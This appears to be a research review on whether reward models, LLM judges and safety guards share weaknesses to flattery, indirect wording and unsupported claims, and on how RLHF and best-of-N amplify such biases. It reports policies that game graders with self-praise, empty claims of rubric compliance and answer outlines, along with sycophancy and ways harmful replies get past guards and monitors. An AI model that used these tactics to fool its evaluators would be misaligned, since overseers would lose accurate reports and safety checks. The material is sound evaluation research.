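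Karne also tested the cause inside Qwen3Guard, with the same kind of intervention that Xu and colleagues used on LLM judges. The guard originally flagged 26% of the indirect requests that the chat model had answered. Steering the guard along the direction from indirect to blunt wording, with the text unchanged, raised that share to 100%. Steering it by the same amount in a random direction had no effect.

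A direction computed only from harmless requests, written both indirectly and bluntly, worked almost as well, raising the share to 96%. These requests contain no harmful intent, so bluntness itself must have driven much of the change. Karne notes that this is one intervention on one guard and treats the result as consistent with the others, not as proof.

A further experiment indicates how a guard might develop such a habit. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, together with ordinary harmless requests. The retrained guard caught 98% of new indirect requests of the kind that the chat model answers, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, up from 0.6%. It had learned to treat indirectness as a sign that a request was unsafe, because all the deliberately indirect requests in its training data were unsafe.

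When Karne instead used harmless requests in all three wordings, false alarms fell to 1.1% and the guard still caught 89% of harmful requests. Another version of the guard made the opposite mistake. It was trained on harmful requests in their original wording and many safe requests that resembled harmful ones, and it caught only 4% of the indirect harmful requests because it had learned to discount the indirect style. Karne concludes that a style of wording becomes a shortcut when it appears under only one label.

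Karne's experiments are good support for the separate-cues view, at least for guards. The same guard learned to associate a style with harm or with safety, depending on which label the style came with. A guard could learn to associate kind wording with safety in the same way if its safe training examples were kinder than its unsafe ones. This is plausible for Qwen3Guard, because a model without safety training wrote the unsafe replies in its training data. But Karne's experiments varied bluntness and harmful vocabulary, and nobody has repeated them with kind wording.

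### Missing alarming words and added pleasant ones

An indirect harmful request can be cold and businesslike. It differs from the blunt version mainly in lacking alarming words. A guard that misses it has failed to recognize harm without those words, which is a different weakness from passing harmful text because it contains a compliment.

Suppose a guard adds up points for suspicion and flags anything above 5. A blunt request scores 8, and an indirect version with no kind words scores 3, so the indirect version passes. If adding a kind sentence takes off 1 point, the blunt request scores 7 and the guard still flags it. The kind sentence would change the result only for requests that scored between 5 and 6 without it. This guard would be seriously vulnerable to indirect wording but only slightly to kindness, so training it to ignore compliments would do almost nothing about the indirect requests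 that get through.

Rewriting a text to make it kinder tends to remove harsh words as well as add warm ones, so it usually can't separate the effects of the two changes. The moderation audit has a similar problem, because implicit hate speech contains few alarming words whether or not it contains positive ones. Adding a sentence and leaving the rest of the text unchanged avoids this problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did this, as did *Style Over Substance*, but most of what they added was safety-signalling text or a claim of some kind.

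No study published by the end of November 2026 appears to have tested praise or warmth alone on a current guard. The closest test on replies added a friendly closing, but it used older, general-purpose judges. The closest test on requests reworded them politely, which also made them longer. Both results suggest that warmth has little if any effect on how often harmful text is missed.

Praise might still affect guards differently from politeness. A user can flatter a chatbot while asking for something harmful, and a chatbot can flatter the user while providing it, so researchers would need to test guards on both requests and replies. They would also need to record the guard's numerical rating where one is available, because a compliment could shift the rating towards "safe" without changing the verdict. If indirect wording had already brought a harmful request close to the threshold, that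 small shift could be enough to let it through.

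## Whether the weaknesses overlap and have a common source

No study published by the end of November 2026 appears to have tested the same pleasing text on a reward model, an LLM judge and a safety guard, so nobody knows how much their weaknesses overlap. There is more evidence about possible common sources. One is human raters, who reward agreement with the user, but only slightly, and often because the user is right. Another is the language models themselves, since developers usually build all three kinds of evaluator from them and they show sycophancy before they learn from any ratings.

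### Agreement in human ratings

Human preference ratings influence reward models and judges more directly than guards, which are trained on labels for harm rather than preference. A guard would pick up a bias towards agreement mainly from the chat model it is built on or from the models that labelled its data.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that raters reward agreement. It recorded features of each reply in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, such as whether the reply was truthful and whether it matched the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred, with the others held fixed. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

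Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters chose. *PARROT* (2025), a later paper on sycophancy, reports that such matching raised a reply's chance of being chosen by about 6%, an estimate based on roughly 15,000 comparisons. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

But users are often right, and a reply that agrees with a correct claim should win. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote on replies to their own questions. For Community Alignment, the newest dataset, people in five countries chose among four replies designed to capture differences in values.

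The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left about 41,800. A language model gave each claim a label, such as valid, invalid or contested, and rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The team then calculated an agreeability gap, the percentage of comparisons in which the winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

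In HH-RLHF, the winner was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. The gaps also varied with the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
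| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favored agreement much more when the claim was valid than when it was an invalid moral claim, which fits the warranted-warmth view. Chatbot Arena fits that view much less well, because its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where agreement is least deserved. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims.

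The study counted inappropriate agreement separately. When exactly one of two replies agreed inappropriately, raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to what Sharma and colleagues' estimate suggests. The two papers therefore disagree more about how much of raters' preference for agreement is a mistake than about how strong that preference is.

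Raters disliked unwarranted correction more strongly. When only one of the two replies wrongly challenged a valid claim, that reply lost about 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 60% in the other two datasets. Those choices are sensible, but a reward model that can't distinguish a mistaken correction from a sound one could learn from them to mark down both.

Even perfect raters could teach a reward model to favor agreement. Suppose users are right in 80 of 100 conversations, and raters always choose the accurate reply. The raters will then choose the reply that agrees with the user 80 times. A reward model that can't check the claims will best predict their choices by scoring agreement higher, even though the raters rewarded only accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar point about datasets that contain many valid claims.

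The raters' situation also matters. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was 21.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 points when the user invited it. When the user made an invalid claim but welcomed criticism, the less agreeable reply did slightly better. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. The researchers suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters explain some of these differences, since someone voting on a reply to their own question has a different role from someone paid to assess it.

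A language model graded all the claims and replies, so its grades could reflect the weakness under study. If it missed a user's mistake, it would count agreement with that mistake as appropriate. Two other graders also found a positive gap in every dataset, but any two of the three gave the same verdict on which reply, if either, was more agreeable in only 54–61% of pairs. The researchers didn't train reward models on the data, so they measured which replies the labels favor, not what an evaluator learns from the labels.

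### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, investigated where sycophancy in the models that write replies comes from. Developers first train such a model to predict ordinary text, then fine-tune it on example requests and replies, and then train it on preferences. The researchers tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage, using three published benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic responses across the three models.

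| Behavior | After predicting text | After example replies | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Validating the user or avoiding blunt advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

In these models, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The largest effect was on Tülu 3, which sided with users' opinions 84.8% of the time before preference training and 92.0% after.

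Yang and colleagues also looked for the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal state that made it more or less sycophantic, then measured how strongly each dataset activated that direction. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets contained example replies, not preference pairs. Example replies also made up much more of the data. The researchers caution that a high score suggests, but doesn't prove, that a dataset strengthens sycophancy.

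These results don't entirely rule out human raters as a source of sycophancy. If older chat models wrote some of the example replies, the sycophancy in those replies could come from the human ratings used to train the older models. Retraining a model on examples written only by people would help to settle this.

The results make an early common source more plausible for the evaluators' weaknesses, because reward models, LLM judges and safety guards usually start from such models. But the benchmarks measured what models write, and a model that tends to agree with users won't necessarily give higher scores to other models' responses that do the same.

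### Shared base models and borrowed labels

A reward model's token rankings show that it keeps some of its base model's leanings, and LLM judges favor answers from models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without a reference answer, and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to the judge's own. One judge from the Qwen2.5 family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model got only 41% right and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

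Fein and colleagues found a related problem in reward models, whose scores rose or fell with how closely a reply resembled the writing of particular language models. They also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked replies from their own base-model family slightly higher. Neither result directly concerns warmth, but if a family's chat models write warmly, an evaluator that prefers the family's style could also favor warmth.

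Labels can carry a bias from one model family to another, for example when a judge from one company labels the preference pairs for another company's reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges chose the agreeable reply far more often than reward models did. Replacing human labels with those judges' labels might therefore make reward models more sycophantic, although the researchers did not test this.

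Reward training can also create a preference that people don't share. Bharadwaj and colleagues edited five features into replies. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. However, sycophancy was an exception, and the average mostly reflects preferences for features such as jargon and vagueness, which have little to do with pleasing people.

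The clearest data link between reward models and guards is WildGuard, whose data was part of those reward models' training data. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a paper on safety evaluation, describes the WildGuard guard as detecting malicious prompts, harmful replies and refusals. If its data created a shared weakness, refusal language would be the most likely trigger. Compliments would be less likely, because nothing in those three tasks obviously rewards them.

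### How often language models make the same mistakes

Evaluators also make many of the same errors for reasons that may be unrelated to pleasing text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture in a larger set of 349. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

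Researchers can express this overlap as the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, making the nine judges equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

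Stronger judges' errors can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of replies. Each judge was 91–93% accurate, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a separate set of pairs about safety, their average accuracy was 71%, and their errors were so similar that the three judges, though from different companies, gave only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

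Models can make the same errors without sharing training, because some items are hard for everyone and some labels are wrong. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much human labellers disagreed, explained at most about a third of the lost accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between the strong judges barely changed on general questions and fell slightly on safety questions. Rao and Callison-Burch list several other possible causes of the overlap they found, including unstated grading conventions and a tendency not to award top marks, and say their data can't distinguish between them.

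Hossain and colleagues also tested one possible common cause, training judges with reinforcement learning. They trained three small models this way, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so the training did not make the judges' mistakes more alike.

These studies give good reason to distrust agreement between judges, but none of them varied the warmth or flattery of a reply.

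### What a shared cue would do to stacked checks

Developers often use several checks on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if every layer fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, enough layers can reduce the chance that all of them fail to one in ten billion. Real checks can fall well short of this. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on AI agents' actions. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. When one of those judges was paired with a set of fixed rules, 1.3% got past both, about as independence would predict.

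An invented example shows how flattery could have this effect. Suppose a developer adds a reply to a training set only if a reward model, a judge and a guard all pass it. Of 10,000 bad replies, 2,000 contain flattery. Each evaluator passes 40% of the flattering replies (800) and 5% of the others (400), for a total of 1,200, or 12% of the bad replies.

A developer who knew only the 12% figure and assumed independent errors would expect 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12 of the bad replies to pass all three evaluators. That is 0.17%, or about 17 replies. But flattery makes all three more likely to fail on the same replies:

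| Bad replies | Number | Chance of passing all three | Number that pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| With flattery | 2,000 | 0.4³ = 6.4% | 128 |
| Without flattery | 8,000 | 0.05³ = 0.0125% | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.29% | 129 |

About seven and a half times as many bad replies get through as the developer expected, and nearly all of them contain flattery, even though the evaluators' errors are independent within each row. If every bad reply contained flattery, 640 (6.4%) would get through.

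Far fewer bad replies pass all three evaluators if one of them ignores flattery. Suppose the guard passes 5% of bad replies whether they flatter or not, while the other two behave as before. Then only about 17 of the 10,000 replies pass all three. If every bad reply flattered, 80 would pass instead of 640. Limited evidence suggests that this assumption about the guard may be closer to the truth, since friendly and polite wording had little effect on guards.

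Separate cues could also defeat the checks. If flattery worked only on the reward model, self-praise only on the judge, and a claim to have refused only on the guard, a reply containing all three would have the same 6.4% chance of passing. Such replies would be rare unless something encouraged models to combine the cues. A shared cue is more dangerous because one sentence can weaken all three checks.

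### The missing experiment

The closest studies each leave out one kind of evaluator. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to reward models, judges and people, but not to guards. The audit *Style Over Substance* gave judges and guards the same additions and found that their blind spots differed, but it left out reward models and didn't test praise. *Who Judges the Judges?* lists other comparisons, including one of nearly 20 harmfulness metrics and judges, but these cover only safety evaluation.

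A proper test of overlap would start with replies that all three evaluators should reject, such as harmful replies to harmful requests. A reward model should score these below a refusal, a judge with safety criteria should fail them, and a guard should flag them. A flattering but incorrect algebra solution would be unsuitable because a guard should classify it as safe. The test also needs harmless replies of good and poor quality to show whether a compliment affects the reward model and the judge when safety isn't at issue.

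Researchers would then make seven versions of every reply. One would be unaltered, five would each add one kind of pleasing text, and the last would add a neutral sentence of the same length. The added text should go in the same place each time, because it may have a different effect at the start of a reply than at the end.

Tests of sycophancy need an extra control, because a sentence that agrees with the user usually also makes a claim. Suppose the user writes that the requested information is harmless. The sycophantic version would say, "You're right that this is harmless," and the control would say only, "This is harmless." If both versions raise the scores equally, the increase comes from the claim rather than the agreement.

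The evaluators' outputs are not directly comparable, so each evaluator needs its own pass mark. The reward model's pass mark applies to the difference between its scores for the harmful reply and for a fixed refusal of the same request. The judge could give a grade and the guard a probability. Researchers could set each pass mark so that 5% of the harmful replies with the neutral sentence pass, then keep that mark for the other versions.

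The main result would be how far each kind of text raises the pass rate above that 5%. To measure overlap, the researchers would count the replies that pass all three evaluators and compare the total with the number expected if the evaluators' errors were independent. Some harmful replies are hard for any evaluator to recognize, so some overlap will occur even with the neutral sentence. Only the additional overlap with a compliment would be evidence of a shared weakness for compliments.

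This requires a large sample. If each evaluator independently passed 10% of the flattering replies, only one in 1,000 would pass all three, and a test with 300 replies would probably find none. Comparing the changes in score would need fewer replies. If the compliments that raise the reward model's score the most also lower the guard's estimate of harm the most, the two evaluators probably respond to something in common, even if few verdicts change.

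People would read the same versions and judge how good each reply is and whether it is harmful. A compliment might reasonably affect their judgment of quality but should not affect their judgment of harm. The readers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study agreed so little that three readers per pair may be too few.

The researchers could look for a common cause by training all three evaluators twice from the same base model, once on ordinary data and once on data in which compliments appear equally often with good and bad labels. If the balanced data shrank the weakness in all three, the training data would be at least part of the cause. If the weakness stayed the same, the base model would be a more likely source.

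Current evidence gives little reason to expect cheerful text to mislead all three evaluators, since judges gave lower scores to science and mathematics answers that contained it. Text that makes a claim may be more likely to mislead them all. Reward models often accepted a user's wrong answer, one small judge gave higher scores to replies that included claims of careful revision, and some guards missed harm in replies that included claims of refusal. In each case, the evaluator could have checked the claim against the rest of the reply or its own knowledge. The experiment should therefore include plain, unfriendly versions of the same claims to test whether the evaluators share a weakness for pleasant language or a tendency to accept claims without checking them.

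## What a model learns when it is trained against these evaluators

Training a model against a biased evaluator can turn the evaluator's slight preference into the model's usual behavior. The mathematics applies to any trait the evaluator favors, including flattery, agreement and claims of correctness. In experiments, policies learned to add good wishes or self-praise when researchers deliberately rewarded these additions. In ordinary training, the best-documented exploit is claiming to be correct without support. There is less evidence that policies learn flattery from real evaluators.

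### How training multiplies a small preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyzes the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is to earn as much reward as possible without drifting too far from the starting model. If training reached that goal exactly, the probability of each reply to a prompt would be:

new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

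Here β sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the starting model. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's replies flatter the user, and flattery adds 0.5 to a reply's reward but makes no other difference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a labeller choosing the flattering reply 62% of the time, which is a mild preference. Training multiplies the odds of flattery, initially 3 to 7, by e^(0.5 × β):

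| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of replies that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% |

The evaluator's bias is the same in every row. Only the pressure to earn reward increases.

The paper's main theorem covers any trait:

change in the trait's share = covariance(trait, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is positive when replies with the trait tend to have higher exponential weights. In the example with β = 1, flattering replies have a weight of 1.65 and the others a weight of 1, so Z is 1.19. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.136. Dividing by 1.19 gives 0.114, so the share of flattering replies rises from 30% to 41%.

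Because of the product 0.3 × 0.7, a trait that is rare at the start grows little. If only 1% of the starting model's replies flattered, the share at β = 4 would be about 7%, and a model that never flattered could not learn to do so this way. Similarly, a model that gives the same answer whatever the user believes has little room to become more sycophantic.

The formula describes an endpoint that real training may not reach. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) reports runs in which the researchers raised the reward for two formatting features and varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Halving that penalty should in theory double the eventual change, but the change grew by only about 40% and levelled off below the prediction. Flattery might behave differently from formatting, but the percentages in the table are best read as illustrations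 of the mechanism.

### Best-of-N and extreme scores

Best-of-N sampling also amplifies a bias, even though it leaves the model itself unchanged. It depends only on how the replies rank. For each reply, let U be the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher. The corresponding theorem is:

change in the trait's share = N × covariance(trait, U^(N − 1))

When N = 16, U^(N − 1) is about 0.2 for a reply that scores higher than 90% of the others and about 0.00003 for a median reply. The traits that matter are therefore those common among the very highest-scoring replies.

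If flattery were the only thing that affected the score, the highest-scoring of N replies would flatter whenever at least one of them did. If 30% of replies flatter to begin with, that happens 51% of the time with two replies, 76% with four and 94% with eight. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same percentages as a bonus of 0.5, because either would rank every flattering reply above the rest. In practice, replies differ in many other ways that usually outweigh a bonus as small as 0.01.

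Extreme scores can even reverse the direction of the change. Suppose 30% of replies agree with a mistaken user and always score 1. The other 70% correct the user, and 95% of these score 0 while 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.15, and at β = 1 its share rises to 37%. But at β = 2 its share falls to 13%, because the few corrections that score 3 now have very large weights.

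Conversely, an evaluator may score corrections higher on average and still train a model to be sycophantic if a few sycophantic replies get exceptionally high scores. Skew rates can't rule this out because they don't measure the size of each preference.

### How often the reward favors agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that a reward model may not favor agreement on average, even when the labellers usually do. If the model fits the labels perfectly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds of a labeller choosing agreement. Log-odds give great weight to lopsided choices, so a few cases where labellers almost always prefer the correction can outweigh many where they slightly prefer agreement.

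The modest preference for inappropriate agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in two datasets doesn't settle what a reward model trained on those labels would favor. Suppose labellers prefer nine in ten agreeing replies to a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is dangerous and they prefer it only 1% of the time. They then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model scores agreement lower than correction on average.

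The researchers also measured the gap directly, using prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models then scored the replies.

On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection by another model produced more sycophancy on these prompts and less on the rest. The overall effect of optimization therefore depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the score gaps. That other model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

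The 30–40% figure may be too high for current reward models, because the three tested were small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters) and fairly old. The researchers also note that the instruction to support the user may have produced more encouraging or assertive replies, and they did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt had no wrong answer to agree with, since it asked the model for its favorite color and suggested blue.

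The paper conjectures that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, because that person shares any misconception in the prompt. A company that trains on its users' ratings collects this kind of label.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that too much emphasis on short-term feedback had pushed the model towards supportive but insincere replies.

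A longer account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no pre-release check specifically measured sycophancy.

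*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats such reports as consistent with its theory. In the theory's terms, the update gave more weight to a signal that favored agreement, which increased the covariance between agreement and reward. The episode is valuable evidence because it involved a widely used product. But the update combined several changes, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, or whether users were rewarding agreement, praise or a warmer tone.

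### Training with a planted bias

Controlled experiments can isolate one kind of pleasing text. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training setup in which researchers plant a known bias in the reward. One LLM judge scores each reply against a rubric, giving the clean reward. A second judge checks only whether the reply contains a chosen feature. If it does, the reply earns a bonus:

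training reward = clean reward + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The clean reward runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus equals half that range. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trains on the combined reward, but the researchers record the two parts separately and can see when they diverge.

The team tested four features: good wishes, self-praise, particular words and a particular layout. They trained separate models on two datasets: HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. They considered exploitation to have started once the training reward had risen clearly above the clean reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring replies.

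| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | Early association with success (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Particular layout | Did not begin | |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Particular layout | 301 | 0.86 |
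| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Good wishes | Did not begin | |

The exact steps depend somewhat on the thresholds. For the layout feature on VerInstruct, other reasonable thresholds put the start as late as step 443. The other estimates varied much less.

The odds ratios in the last column help explain the timing. They compare how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful replies during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful replies, so training reinforced it along with good answers. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful replies, and the policy took far longer to exploit it. Within each dataset, exploitation began later for features with lower ratios, although each dataset provides only three points. The pattern is weaker across datasets. The use of particular words on VerInstruct had the highest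 ratio, but the policy took longer to exploit it than it took for two of the HealthBench features.

The policy exploited good wishes quickly on HealthBench but never on VerInstruct. The researchers suggest this is because warm closing remarks are rare in instruction-following tasks. This agrees with the theorem, since training has little chance to reinforce a trait that rarely occurs. The untrained model produced good wishes in about 99% of attempts when asked to, so inability can't be the reason. It produced the layout in only 66% of attempts, and the layout spread more slowly once exploitation had begun.

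The damage depended on which feature the planted bias rewarded. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. With the bonus for good wishes, the score was 43.2, so most of the gain from training was lost. With the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1, well below the untrained model's score. A likely reason is that a reply can include good wishes and still give sound medical advice, whereas self-praise may have replaced the advice.

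Training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on a separate instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares replies, the same model scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the habits it learned also raised its score from that judge. If so, a second LLM judge may not detect the damage done by training against the first. However, the differences on Arena-Hard are small, and each result comes from a single training run.

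A monitor can also miss good wishes. The researchers had a language model check the policy's reasoning and answers for signs of reward hacking at 16 points during each run. It flagged none of the three HealthBench runs in which exploitation had occurred, including the one with good wishes. A friendly closing in a reply to a patient looks normal, and the monitor assessed each point in training separately, so it could not detect that the phrase was becoming more common.

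CHERRL shows how a policy responds to a bias but not whether real judges have that bias. In the tests described earlier, judges usually scored cheerful answers lower. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a claim of careful revision raised a small judge's scores, but by much less than the planted bonus. With a smaller bonus of 0.3, the HealthBench policy still exploited particular words, but it started at step 133 instead of step 91. The researchers did not test bonuses below 0.3.

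### Claims of correctness in ordinary training

Policies also learn to make unsupported claims even when nobody plants a bias. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing small models for rubric-based training, both using a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In the conventional method, the teacher wrote answers and the small model learned to imitate them. In the alternative, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

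After the conventional preparation and 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, 75.2% of replies mentioned the rubric or asserted their own quality. When one prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the judge gave full marks to a reply that claimed to contain a full derivation, be at least 7,000 words long and meet the rubric's criteria. A reply from the other model gave actual formulas but scored 0.648 out of 1.

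The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged replies, but told it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that supported each score. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instruction. Checking that the quoted text existed and contained the required content lowered the score by only another 0.02.

So the judge could identify many of the empty claims but had not checked for them. Its original scores had also become much less useful for training. In 41.2% of prompt groups, all eight replies received full marks from the rubric, so the rubric score could not show which reply was better.

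Regrading barely changed the score of the model prepared by the alternative method, which fell from 0.894 to 0.889. But the team regraded only flagged replies, which made up just 1.7% of this model's replies, and a stricter judge might have lowered the scores of the others too. The low rate of flagged replies is better evidence that the preparation mattered than the small drop in score.

The self-praise may have started with the teacher, which was instructed to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance, that the small model copied these claims, and that reinforcement learning then made them more common.

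In another run, the teacher had no instruction to maximize the score, and the policy learned to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as "provide a quantitative example" but gave no example, and it received 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of replies as possible outlines, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Changing the teacher's instructions changed the exploit, but in both runs the judge gave credit for content that the reply only claimed or promised.

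Neither exploit depends on warmth, and other evidence suggests that judges also reward replies that fall short in much subtler ways. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a policy against GPT-4o-mini, a relatively weak judge. At regular intervals, three stronger judges rechecked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. In the medical runs, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

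The researchers sorted more than 53,000 of these errors. The judges gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, for information the reply never stated, and for replies that were only broadly on topic. None of the categories involves praise or friendliness, so a policy can earn a lot of undeserved reward without either. Praise may still have affected the judges, because the researchers looked for reasons why a reply failed a criterion and not for the style that might have distracted the judge.

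Flattery has also appeared in rubric-based training. The CHERRL paper cites several teams that had already encountered exploits such as self-praise and a flattering tone. Those observations alone can't establish that the judge's bias caused the flattery. A better test would be to add compliments to the trained model's replies, or remove them, and see whether the judge's scores change.

### When a guard's verdict enters the reward

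A safety guard shapes what a policy learns only if its verdict enters the reward, for example as a penalty for each flagged reply. Even occasional mistakes by the guard can then matter a great deal. If the penalty is 2 points and the guard flags every plainly harmful reply, but a false claim to have refused gets one harmful reply in ten past it, adding that claim lowers the average penalty for a harmful reply from 2 points to 1.8. The one-in-ten rate is close to the error rate that *Style Over Substance* found in its two most vulnerable judges for text that adds claims.

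On average, the claim reduces the penalty on a harmful reply by only 0.2 points. But at β = 4, training multiplies the odds that a harmful reply includes the claim by about 300, because the few replies that pass avoid the whole penalty and the exponential weight magnifies their advantage. Genuine refusals also avoid the penalty and would also become more common. Whether genuine refusals or disguised harmful replies end up more common would depend on which the rest of the reward favors.

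Friendly and polite wording had little effect on guards, so a model trained against them would gain less reward by adding it. None of the training studies cited here included a guard's verdict in the reward, and the example assumes that training reaches the ideal endpoint.

### A style, a habit or an aim

A policy that produces pleasing text might have learned a style, such as ending every reply with good wishes. It might instead have learned to agree with the user, so what it writes depends on what the user believes. Or it might have learned to aim for the grader's approval, so its behavior depends on what it predicts the grader will reward. All three can earn the same reward in training but lead to different behavior afterwards.

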